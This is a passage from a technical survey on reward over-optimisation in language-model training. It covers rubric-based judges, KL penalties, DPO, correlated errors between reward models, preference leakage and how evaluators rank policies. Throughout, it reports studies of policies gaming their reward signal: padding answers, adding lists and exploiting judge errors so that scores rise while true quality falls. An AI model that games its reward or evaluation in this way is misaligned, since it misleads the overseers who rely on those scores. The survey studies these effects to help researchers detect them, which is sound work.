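In recent systems, a large-model judge often replaces the reward model and checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked the criteria that each policy had newly learned to satisfy according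 to its judge. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one.

These results show that the overstatement can differ greatly between two training runs that differ only in their judge. If each run were evaluated by its own judge, the run with the weak judge would look far better than it was. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

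Even when the strong judge was used for training, the panel's preference reversed once the rubrics were removed. With the rubrics, it preferred the final medical policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Judging overall quality without them, it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. An evaluator that uses the same rubric as the training judge can therefore repeat its main error, even if it is a different model. The panel's overall preferences are limited evidence, however, because it was checked against human experts only on individual criteria.

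*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect judges, also concludes that a better judge does not fix a badly specified rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) applies this lesson by re-scoring answers with two judges that are not given the training rubric, one of them from a different model family than the training judge.

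Errors in the training signal don't always do much damage. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used cheap and expensive judges to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, then had three frontier models score the results. Policies trained with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and the estimated cost of grading was 98.8% lower. But on hard medical questions, a policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge ended up worse than the untrained model, even though that judge agreed with the frontier models about as well as Gemma did. This difference wasn't visible in the judges' accuracy before training and appeared only when other models scored the finished policies.

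### How much improvement the data can support

The amount of preference data limits how much a policy can really improve, however high its training score goes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive this limit for a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most K. In their model, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

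√(min(log M, K))

The best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can at most identify the best of those, which gives the log M in the formula. The K comes from the limit on how far the policy may move, since a KL budget of K allows it to pick the best of roughly e^K responses. The lower of these two limits determines the possible gain.

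Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55, or 40%. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further cannot improve it, because the data holds no more information about which responses are better. Any further rise in the training score is error. If two methods train on the same data and one moves the policy much further, its higher score may come entirely from this error.

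To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, a larger and newer version of Gao and colleagues' design. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The pattern also held with a second way of optimising the policy, and with noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

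There is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but the exact formula is less certain, because log M fitted almost as well in several settings and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The theory also assumes that the quality of one response carries no information about that of another, whereas real reward models generalise between similar responses. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training policies, and they have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

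### Are a KL penalty or early stopping enough?

If over-optimisation comes from moving too far from the starting policy, developers could prevent it by limiting that distance. The usual KL penalty is meant to do this, so a separate evaluator might seem unnecessary.

In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, the KL penalty had no such benefit, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, so the proxy overstated the gold score by more. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but Liu, Yu and colleagues also found no benefit from a KL penalty.

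Whether a penalty can protect the policy depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if very large errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution, then loosening the penalty keeps improving the policy. If large errors are more common, some policies can reach any score without being better than the starting model. Large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models the paper measured, but it cautions that this may not hold for future reward signals.

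A KL penalty doesn't make the reward model's score accurate, even in the safer case, where it can keep the policy from getting worse. The example with equal amounts of quality and noise used a normal distribution, so the penalty would work as intended there and quality would keep rising. But the reward model's score would still rise by twice the true gain.

A KL limit does not make different methods comparable either. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. Comparing PPO and DPO policies at the same KL divergence is still fairer than ignoring KL, but their scores may contain different amounts of error.

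A more practical difficulty with early stopping is knowing when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training score peaked at or very near the final checkpoint, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen little reason to stop earlier. With the weak judge, however, the panel's score had peaked around the middle of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the stopping point without an outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. It looks useful for choosing a checkpoint, but it doesn't provide a common scale for comparing methods because it depends on each policy's own probabilities.

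Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh data as the policy changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting PPO into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. In Gao and colleagues' calculation, retraining does not reduce the part of the overstatement caused by random noise.

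### DPO can over-optimise too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, SLiC and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses in a pair. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

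With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under loose constraints, policies often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the method most resistant to this decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted these win rates well, even though it came from experiments with an explicit reward model. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curves but did not stop the decline.

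This happens because preference pairs don't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the starting policy gives each the same probability. One labeller prefers the first response to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses, and it is lowest when they are equal. Probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% therefore fit the data as well as 0.5%, 0.5% and 99%. In the second case, the policy almost always gives the third response, which nobody has rated. When the researchers trained small networks on a single preference pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

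DPO's implicit reward is also a poor evaluator. The log-ratio term in its formula, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β times the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. By this measure, any change from that starting point looks like an improvement, even one that makes the policy worse. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how accurately the implicit reward ordered preference pairs and how good the policy's summaries were.

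Using one policy's implicit reward to score other policies avoids the circularity, but implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data, starting from models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Both kinds were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit models were more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Across five kinds of shift in the data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. The shifts included responses from a language model that had not contributed to the training data, as happens whenever an evaluator scores a new policy.

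A fair comparison of PPO and DPO therefore needs a reward model that trained neither policy. PPO's reward model would score the PPO policy too highly wherever the policy had learned to exploit that model's errors. The DPO policy may share some of those errors if both methods used the same preference pairs, but it was not optimized against the reward model. The RSO experiments by Liu, Zhao and colleagues roughly indicate the size of this bias. Policies trained on pairs labelled by the reward model had win rates 9.0 to 10.5 points higher under that reward model than under a separate one. For policies trained on the original human pairs, the difference was 7.1 to 8.3 points. Much of the inflation was therefore common to all the methods, perhaps because of how the researchers chose checkpoints. The remaining difference is only a few points, but many published comparisons between alignment methods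 are decided by leads of that size.

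## How independent a held-out reward model is

A reward model held out of training and selection can still make the same mistakes as the reward model that supplied the training signal, and both will then overrate the same policies. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. The table orders the common arrangements from least to most independent.

| Evaluator | Errors it no longer shares with the training reward model | What the two still share |
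|---|---|---|
| The same model | None | Everything |
| Same data, new random seed | Those due to initial weights and the order of the data | Labels, raters, prompts, base model |
| Other half of the same dataset | Also those due to particular examples and labelling slips | Raters and their instructions, the kinds of prompts and responses, base model |
| Different data and base model | Also those peculiar to one group of raters or one pretraining run | Biases common to most raters and most language models |
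| People, or a program that checks answers | Also those that come from learning a score from examples | With people, any bias that also shaped the training labels; with a program, very little, but it covers only what it can check |

Real evaluators can fall between these rows. The separate reward model in the RSO experiments used a different base model but the same preference data, while Meta's second reward model for Llama 2 was trained on different data.

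### How shared errors distort a score

The earlier noise example gave quality and each reward model's error a variance of 1, and assumed that the two models' errors were unrelated. Suppose instead that the errors have correlation r. If a policy's selected responses score 2 under the training reward model, then

expected true quality = 2 × 1/2 = 1

expected held-out score = 2 × (1 + r)/2 = 1 + r

The denominator is the variance of the training score. In the second numerator, the 1 comes from the quality that both models detect, and the r comes from the error they share. With r = 0, the held-out score is right. With r = 0.5, it is 1.5, so half of the overstatement remains. With r = 1, it equals the training score.

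A researcher who has only the two scores sees a gap of 1 − r, but the training score is actually too high by 1. With r = 0.8, the training score is 2 and the held-out score is 1.8. The run looks healthy because the gap is only 0.2, although 0.8 of the held-out score is error.

Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, method A, trained against the reward model, truly gained 1, and method B, trained on human labels, gained 1.5. If B has not learned any of the reward models' errors, the two methods score the same at a correlation of r = 0.5, and A wrongly scores higher at any correlation above that.

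The same arithmetic applies to training with a KL penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the gain that an evaluator e will report when a policy is optimal for a training score s:

gain in e = Cov(e, exp(s/β)) / E[exp(s/β)]

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses to a prompt. If the scores are jointly normal, the right-hand side simplifies to Cov(e, s)/β. With β = 1, this again gives 2 for the training score, 1 + r for the held-out score and 1 for true quality. Halving β doubles all three, so it also doubles the error in the held-out score.

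An evaluator can be more accurate without being more independent. If the held-out model's error has standard deviation σ instead of 1, its expected score is 1 + rσ. This is 1.4 for a model with σ = 1 and r = 0.4, and 1.3 for one with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.6. The second model is better despite its higher correlation, because the expected score depends on the product rσ. Averaging several held-out models doesn't help much. If each one's errors have correlation r with the training model's, the expected average is still 1 + r, with less random variation.

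The two models' scores are not enough to determine r. Suppose the scores each have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.75 on ordinary responses. Quality could have a variance of 1, with each model's errors having a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the other's. Or quality could have a variance of 1.5, with uncorrelated errors that each have a variance of 0.5. In both cases, a policy selected for a training score of 2 gets a held-out score of 1.5, but its true gain is 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside reference, such as human judgments.

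Reward models can share errors without any contact between them. Suppose two companies train reward models on different base models, with different raters and prompts. In both datasets the longer answer usually contains more useful information, so raters tend to choose it, and both models learn to add 0.3 to the score for every extra 100 words. A policy trained against the first model then learns to pad its answers from 200 words to 400 without adding information. Both models' scores rise by 0.6. The second model therefore predicts that raters will pick the padded answer over the original 65% of the time, even though it was not used to train the policy.

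### Shared data and shared pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that the split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues could miss shared errors, partly because both sets of reward models started from language models with the same pretraining. To measure how much this matters, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

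The 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when one model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choices. The average score rose from 0.67 before selection to 2.88 according to the model that did the picking, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to models from different runs. An evaluator from the same pretraining run would therefore detect an overstatement of 0.25, less than half of the 0.53 that one from a different run would detect. Even 0.53 is probably too low, because all five pretraining runs used the same body of text and every reward model learned from the same labels.

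The researchers also warn that evaluators trained on the same preference data as the reward model being optimised can overestimate performance. They evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2's win rates showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning, including declines as the policy moved further from its starting point. PaLM 2 differed from the T5 model in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

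They also found real cases of the padding in the thought experiment. They trained policies against the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, hoping that one model's errors would cancel another's. Summaries still grew to twice their original length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. About half of a helpful assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. The individual reward models pushed policies in the same direction, so any of them would have made a poor check on the others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that averaging more reward models brings the policy closer to the one that their expected score would produce, so any bias in that score remains.

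A small gap between two evaluators is therefore hard to interpret. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. One model of each pair chose the best of up to 256 responses, and the other scored the choices. With standard reward models, the gap between the two scores grew with the number of responses. The gap stayed much smaller with the paper's compositional models. A compositional model uses a language model to rate a response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, then combines the ratings and the response's length using learned weights.

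The two compositional models could differ only in their 14 weights, because the same language model supplied the ratings for both. If it rated confident falsehoods as factual, both would make the same error and still agree. Their close agreement could therefore mean that the method makes fewer errors or that the two models share nearly all of them. Evaluators that did not share the feature ratings provide better evidence. Measured against public reward models from a different model family, the compositional models again drifted less than the standard ones. Go and colleagues also used Claude 2 as a judge because it had not rated the features. On Anthropic's data, Claude 2 preferred the response chosen by the standard model to a random one 59% of the time. For the compositional model built on the same 3-billion-parameter language model, the figure was 74%. The advantage is therefore likely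 to be at least partly real.

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) evaluates policies with an "Autorater", a small T5 model trained on the test set of each preference dataset, and describes it as independent of the reward model that the policy optimised. The two models share no training examples, so errors due to particular comparisons should not carry over. But their labels were collected in the same way, and on two of the three tasks the reward models also came from the T5 family. On the third task, GPT-4 supplied the preference ratings, so the training and test sets both reflect GPT-4's preferences. The paper also reports GPT-4's judgments of the policies, which are a more independent check on the tasks with human labels than on the third.

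### Preference leakage between language models

Language models now write much of the data that other models learn from, so a policy and its evaluator can be linked even without shared raters. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for a judge's bias towards policies trained on a related model's output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate policy on each set of answers, and had the same three models compare the policies.

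Their leakage score compares the win rate a policy gets from its own teacher with its average win rate from the two teachers in the comparison. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the student's score is 20%. The score for a pair of policies averages the scores of both students. For policies based on Mistral 7B and taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

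| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data written by a model trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and same model series | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The leakage also depends on the training method. It was 23.6% when the policy learned to imitate the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only labelled the policy's own answers for DPO. A GPT-4o judge would therefore unfairly favour imitation over DPO, even if GPT-4o supplied the training signal for both.

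Most of this leakage seems to come from surface features of the answers. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which teacher had trained a policy 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. Both judges could still be biased, because the score measures only differences between judges and a shared bias cancels out. These experiments used large models as judges. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels could plausibly favour GPT-4o's students too, but the paper did not test this.

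Choosing an evaluator from another developer only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions when both are wrong. This rate is higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, but also for more accurate models. In the formula above, replacing an evaluator with a more accurate one therefore lowers σ but may raise r.

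Even a different kind of model can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges from different companies with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the cases where Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On criteria with several levels, the judges also agreed more with one another, and with Jev, than with the human labels. Some of this may be because the human raters followed unstated conventions that the models could not know about. Still, agreement between two automatic evaluators does not necessarily confirm that they are right, and standard reward models have no obvious protection against the same problem.

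### An evaluator that measures something else

Evaluators are most informative when they can detect errors that the training signal misses. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* is a 2026 example from image generation. The program that labelled its training data read only the text in each image, so a policy could meet its criterion while ruining the rest of the image. The evaluators included GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects are present, and HPSv3, a reward model for human preferences about images.

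Training with FlowDPO, a version of DPO for this kind of image model, raised the text-reading score by 18.6% but lowered GenEval by 27.0% and HPSv3 by 21.3%. Fine-tuning on the preferred images raised all three, so both methods would have looked successful if judged only by the text-reading score used in training.

The result depended on a sampling setting that controls how strongly the prompt guides the image. With weaker guidance, FlowDPO raised HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18, although GenEval still fell slightly. Policies therefore still need to be compared under several settings, even with separate evaluators. The paper also argues that such damage is harder to notice when the training reward already scores the whole image, because the policy can damage the image without lowering the reward. A second preference model may then fail to detect the same flaws. The researchers therefore also asked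 people to compare images for 30 prompts. People generally preferred the visual quality of the paper's own method to the alternatives, but the sample was small.

### Losing independence without training

Researchers also optimise against an evaluator when they use its scores to choose among finished policies, as the InstructGPT team did with its reward model. Suppose a team trains 100 equally good versions of a policy, and the evaluator's average score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top-scoring version's score will be about 0.13 too high on average, or about 0.08 with 10 versions. If the team ran a competing method only once, its own method gains a lead of this size from selection alone. For comparison, the best RRHF variant led PPO by 0.07 in the earlier example.

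Testing on new prompts removes only the part of this inflation that comes from chance in the choice of prompts. The rest comes from the evaluator overrating one version's habits, such as its formatting. It will reappear on any prompts, so detecting it requires a different evaluator.

Using a held-out reward model to choose settings makes it less independent, just as using it to choose checkpoints does. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of combining five reward models. For each method in the main PPO comparison, the researchers picked the KL penalty that gave the best final performance according to the gold reward model, so gold scores helped choose the policies they later evaluated. The effect is probably small here, because the researchers tried only a few penalties, and their preferred methods matched or beat single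 reward models at every one. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided having to choose a checkpoint by always evaluating the final one from reinforcement learning.

Selection can happen across a field even if every team behaves well. Suppose 20 groups each test a new method that makes no difference, and the measured lead over the baseline varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the luckiest group will see a lead of about 0.09. If only that group publishes, and others build on its method because of the score, the evaluator's scores have begun to influence which methods researchers pursue.

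There is a good argument that a fixed evaluator stays useful if researchers use it rarely. Picking one of 100 policies gives the chosen policy at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, of information about the evaluator. Best-of-16 sampling produces a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats per response, or about 900 over 500 prompts. A few selection decisions therefore give far less opportunity to exploit an evaluator's errors than training against it does.

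However, rare use only stops new dependence from building up, and can't remove errors that the evaluator shared with the training signal from the start. If r is 0.8, the held-out score in the example is 1.8 instead of 1 even the first time anyone uses it. Other teams' uses count too. A public reward model may be new to one team after hundreds of others have tuned their methods on it or labelled training data with it. A team can protect itself by choosing settings with one evaluator, saving another for the final comparison, and publishing how many versions each evaluator scored.

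### What a gold reward model can stand for

The clearest evidence of over-optimisation comes from experiments in which a gold reward model replaces people. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define a gold reward as one that perfectly reflects a user's preferences, and note that nobody has direct access to one. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as their gold model, and Go and colleagues used public reward models. These models make errors, as does the gold model Gao and colleagues used.

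This doesn't matter within the experiment, because the gold model supplies the labels. Its preferences are correct by definition, so researchers can measure exactly how far a proxy departs from them. The gold model represents a standard too complex for the proxy to learn fully, which is enough to study how over-optimisation changes with the proxy's size or the amount of data.

It is difficult to draw conclusions about what people prefer from an experiment that treats a gold model's scores as correct. If the gold model overrates long answers, the experiment counts a proxy that does the same as accurate and a policy that pads its answers as improved. It can't detect errors that all reward models share.

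This may help explain why two studies disagree about ensembles. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. When they scored each best-of-n sample by the lowest of the five rewards, they saw no over-optimisation, even with 12,500 samples. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found that five reward models with different pretraining still rewarded the same tricks. The studies also differ in other ways, including how they combined the scores, so the gold model is only one possible explanation.

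Simulated labelling mistakes have a similar limit. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold labels at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. Random flips tend to cancel out as the data grows. But if most raters favour confident answers over accurate ones, every reward model trained on their labels will learn that preference more firmly with more data.

Optimisation can also lead the policy to produce responses unlike those the gold model was trained on. The gold score can then keep rising because the policy has learned to exploit the gold model's errors too, as happened with the reasoning judges described earlier, or fall because of a quirk that people do not share. The general pattern of quality rising and then falling is therefore more likely to hold for human judgements than the exact point at which the fall begins. Researchers could check that point by asking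 people to compare responses from policies just before and well after the gold score's peak.

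## From judging pairs to ranking methods

A reward model that is completely independent of the training signal can still misjudge a third of the response pairs it scores. It may still rank alignment methods correctly, because a ranking averages over hundreds of prompts and many mistakes can cancel out. Whether they do depends on the kind of mistakes, which the usual tests of reward models do little to measure.

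Those tests report pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the reference label marks as better. Someone comparing PPO with DPO needs ranking agreement, which measures how closely the reward model's ordering of whole policies matches the ordering from human votes. A developer choosing a reward model for PPO cares about the quality of the trained policy. A reward model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

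*RewardBench* (2024) tests pairwise accuracy on chat, reasoning and safety prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by giving the reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

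Five of the six categories in RewardBench 2 (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic) test whether the reward model can find the correct response. The sixth, called Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should outscore every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. This category is especially relevant to comparing methods, because if a reward model arbitrarily scores "red" above "green", a policy that answers "red" more often gets a higher score without giving better answers.

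### Random mistakes shrink a lead

Suppose policy A's response is truly better than policy B's on a share w of prompts, and the evaluator identifies the better response with probability p, whichever policy wrote it. A appears to win when it is better and the evaluator is right, or when it is worse and the evaluator is wrong:

observed win rate = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(w − 1/2)

The evaluator's mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, but they can't push it past 50% as long as p is above one half. The better policy therefore still comes out ahead if the researcher uses enough prompts. For a policy that truly wins 60% of the time, the numbers are:

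| Evaluator's accuracy | Expected win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | about 100 |
| 67% | 53.4% | about 830 |
| 57% | 51.4% | about 4,900 |

The last column gives the number of prompts at which a 95% interval around the expected win rate just excludes 50%. About half of experiments with that many prompts could still miss the lead by chance, and cutting that risk to 20% takes roughly twice as many prompts. The required number of prompts grows with 1/(2p − 1)², so it rises steeply as accuracy approaches 50%. Scoring several thousand extra responses with a reward model takes little compute, so even 57% accuracy would be workable if all the model's mistakes were of this kind.

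Noisy human labels also make evaluators look less accurate than they are. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), another reward-model benchmark, reports that agreement between raters is usually at most 70% to 80%. If each label is right 80% of the time, a perfect evaluator will agree with only 80% of the labels. An evaluator with a measured accuracy of 67% is then right about 78% of the time, and needs about 300 prompts instead of 830. This correction assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. If the reward model has learned the raters' biases, its true accuracy is lower than 78%.

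### Systematic mistakes can reverse it

The formula above no longer applies if the evaluator misjudges one policy more often than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a more general version with two separate rates. Write a for the share of A's true wins that the evaluator recognises, and b for the share of B's. Then

observed win rate = wa + (1 − w)(1 − b)

Suppose policy A gives the better answer in 45% of comparisons with policy B. The evaluator wrongly picks B in 20% of the comparisons A should win, and wrongly picks A in 40% of those B should win, perhaps because A formats its answers attractively. A's observed win rate is then 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 58%, so the worse policy appears clearly better.

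This evaluator is right on 69% of pairs, more than either of the imperfect evaluators in the table. An evaluator with 57% accuracy and random mistakes would put A at 49.3%, on the correct side of 50%, although confirming this would take almost 20,000 prompts. The more accurate evaluator therefore gives the wrong answer, yet it would score higher on a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

More prompts make this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval around 58% runs from 48% to 68%, and a careful researcher would call the result unclear. With 1,000 prompts it runs from 55% to 61%, and with 10,000 from 57% to 59%.

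*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this in real comparisons by large-model judges. When GPT-4o mini judged answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary 95% interval never contained the win rate calculated from human labels. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it almost always did. For answers from Qwen3-235B, neither judge's interval ever contained the human win rate. A judge that is reliable for one policy can be misleading for another, and a single accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough to detect this.

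If a researcher has human labels for some of the pairs, they can estimate a and b and solve the equation for w:

w = (observed win rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the example this gives 0.18/0.4 = 45%, the true value. But dividing by 0.4 multiplies any sampling error by 2.5, and a and b are also estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that this correction produced intervals too wide to be useful, while other estimators that combine the same human labels with the judge's verdicts did much better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) set aside a tenth of its human-labelled pairs to correct a judge's win rates for six models, which reduced the bias for all six. In some cases the raw verdicts had put the models in the wrong order, and the corrected win rates came closer to the human ranking. The same arithmetic applies to reward models,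 but it requires human labels for each policy in the comparison, and researchers use reward models to avoid collecting those labels.

### Accuracy and ranking agreement on human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct comparison of pairwise accuracy with ranking agreement. It introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the one they prefer. The benchmark contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on 20 models. These models are now old, but the relationship between the two measures is still informative.

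The researchers calculated how often each evaluator agreed with individual votes, leaving out ties. They then ranked the 20 models by the evaluator's preferences and compared the result with the human ranking using the Spearman correlation, which on the scale used here is 100 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column of the table, derived from the paper's Kendall correlations, shows how many of the 190 pairs of models each evaluator put in the right order, compared with about 95 for guessing.

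| Evaluator | Accuracy on votes | Spearman correlation | Model pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 67.7% | 96.2 | 177 |
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 93.2 | 173 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 90.5 | 169 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 76.1 | 149 |
| Always pick the longer response | 59.8% | 33.5 | 123 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 86.0 | 160 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 57.2% | 54.1 | 130 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 95.5 | 175 |

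InternLM2 1.8B is slightly more accurate than Skywork 27B, but it gets almost a third of the model pairs in the wrong order, while Skywork 27B ranks the models nearly as well as GPT-4o does. This is probably because Skywork's mistakes are spread fairly evenly across the 20 models and cancel out, whereas InternLM2's mistakes favour some models over others.

Always picking the longer response is a pure case of systematic error. This rule is more accurate than Skywork 27B because people often prefer longer answers. But some models usually write more than others, so the rule consistently favours them and ranks models poorly.

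Other figures from the benchmark support this explanation. Frick and colleagues report how many pairs of models each evaluator separates clearly, meaning that the intervals around the two models' scores don't overlap. On the 2,564 mathematics prompts, Skywork 27B's correlation falls to 75.9, and it separates only 25% of the pairs, compared with 67% for Athene 70B. An evaluator whose mistakes are mostly random should behave like this, because it needs many prompts to average them out. The longer-response rule separates 76% of the pairs on the full dataset, more than Skywork's 69%, but it puts many of them in the wrong order, like the evaluator in the 45% example.

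Length is part of the problem for InternLM2 1.8B too. When people preferred the shorter of two responses, its accuracy was 47.9%, worse than guessing, while Skywork's was 54.5%. But GPT-4o's accuracy also dropped on these pairs, to 52.7%, and it still ranked the models very well, so InternLM2 probably has other biases that the length test doesn't detect.

Larger reward models usually ranked the models better than smaller ones from the same family, but the gain varied. InternLM2's correlation rose from 54.1 at 1.8 billion parameters to 76.1 at 7 billion, but only to 76.4 at 20 billion. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model ranked the models less well than its 27-billion-parameter one, with a correlation of 88.1, but was more accurate, at 62.4%. Across families, size was a poor predictor of performance. Athene 8B beat Nemotron 340B on both measures.

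For large-model judges, the prompt mattered as well as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation was 96.7 when it used the Arena-Hard prompt and 85.3 when it used the AlpacaEval prompt, but its accuracy differed by only two points. A researcher who tested the two prompts on individual pairs would probably have considered them interchangeable.

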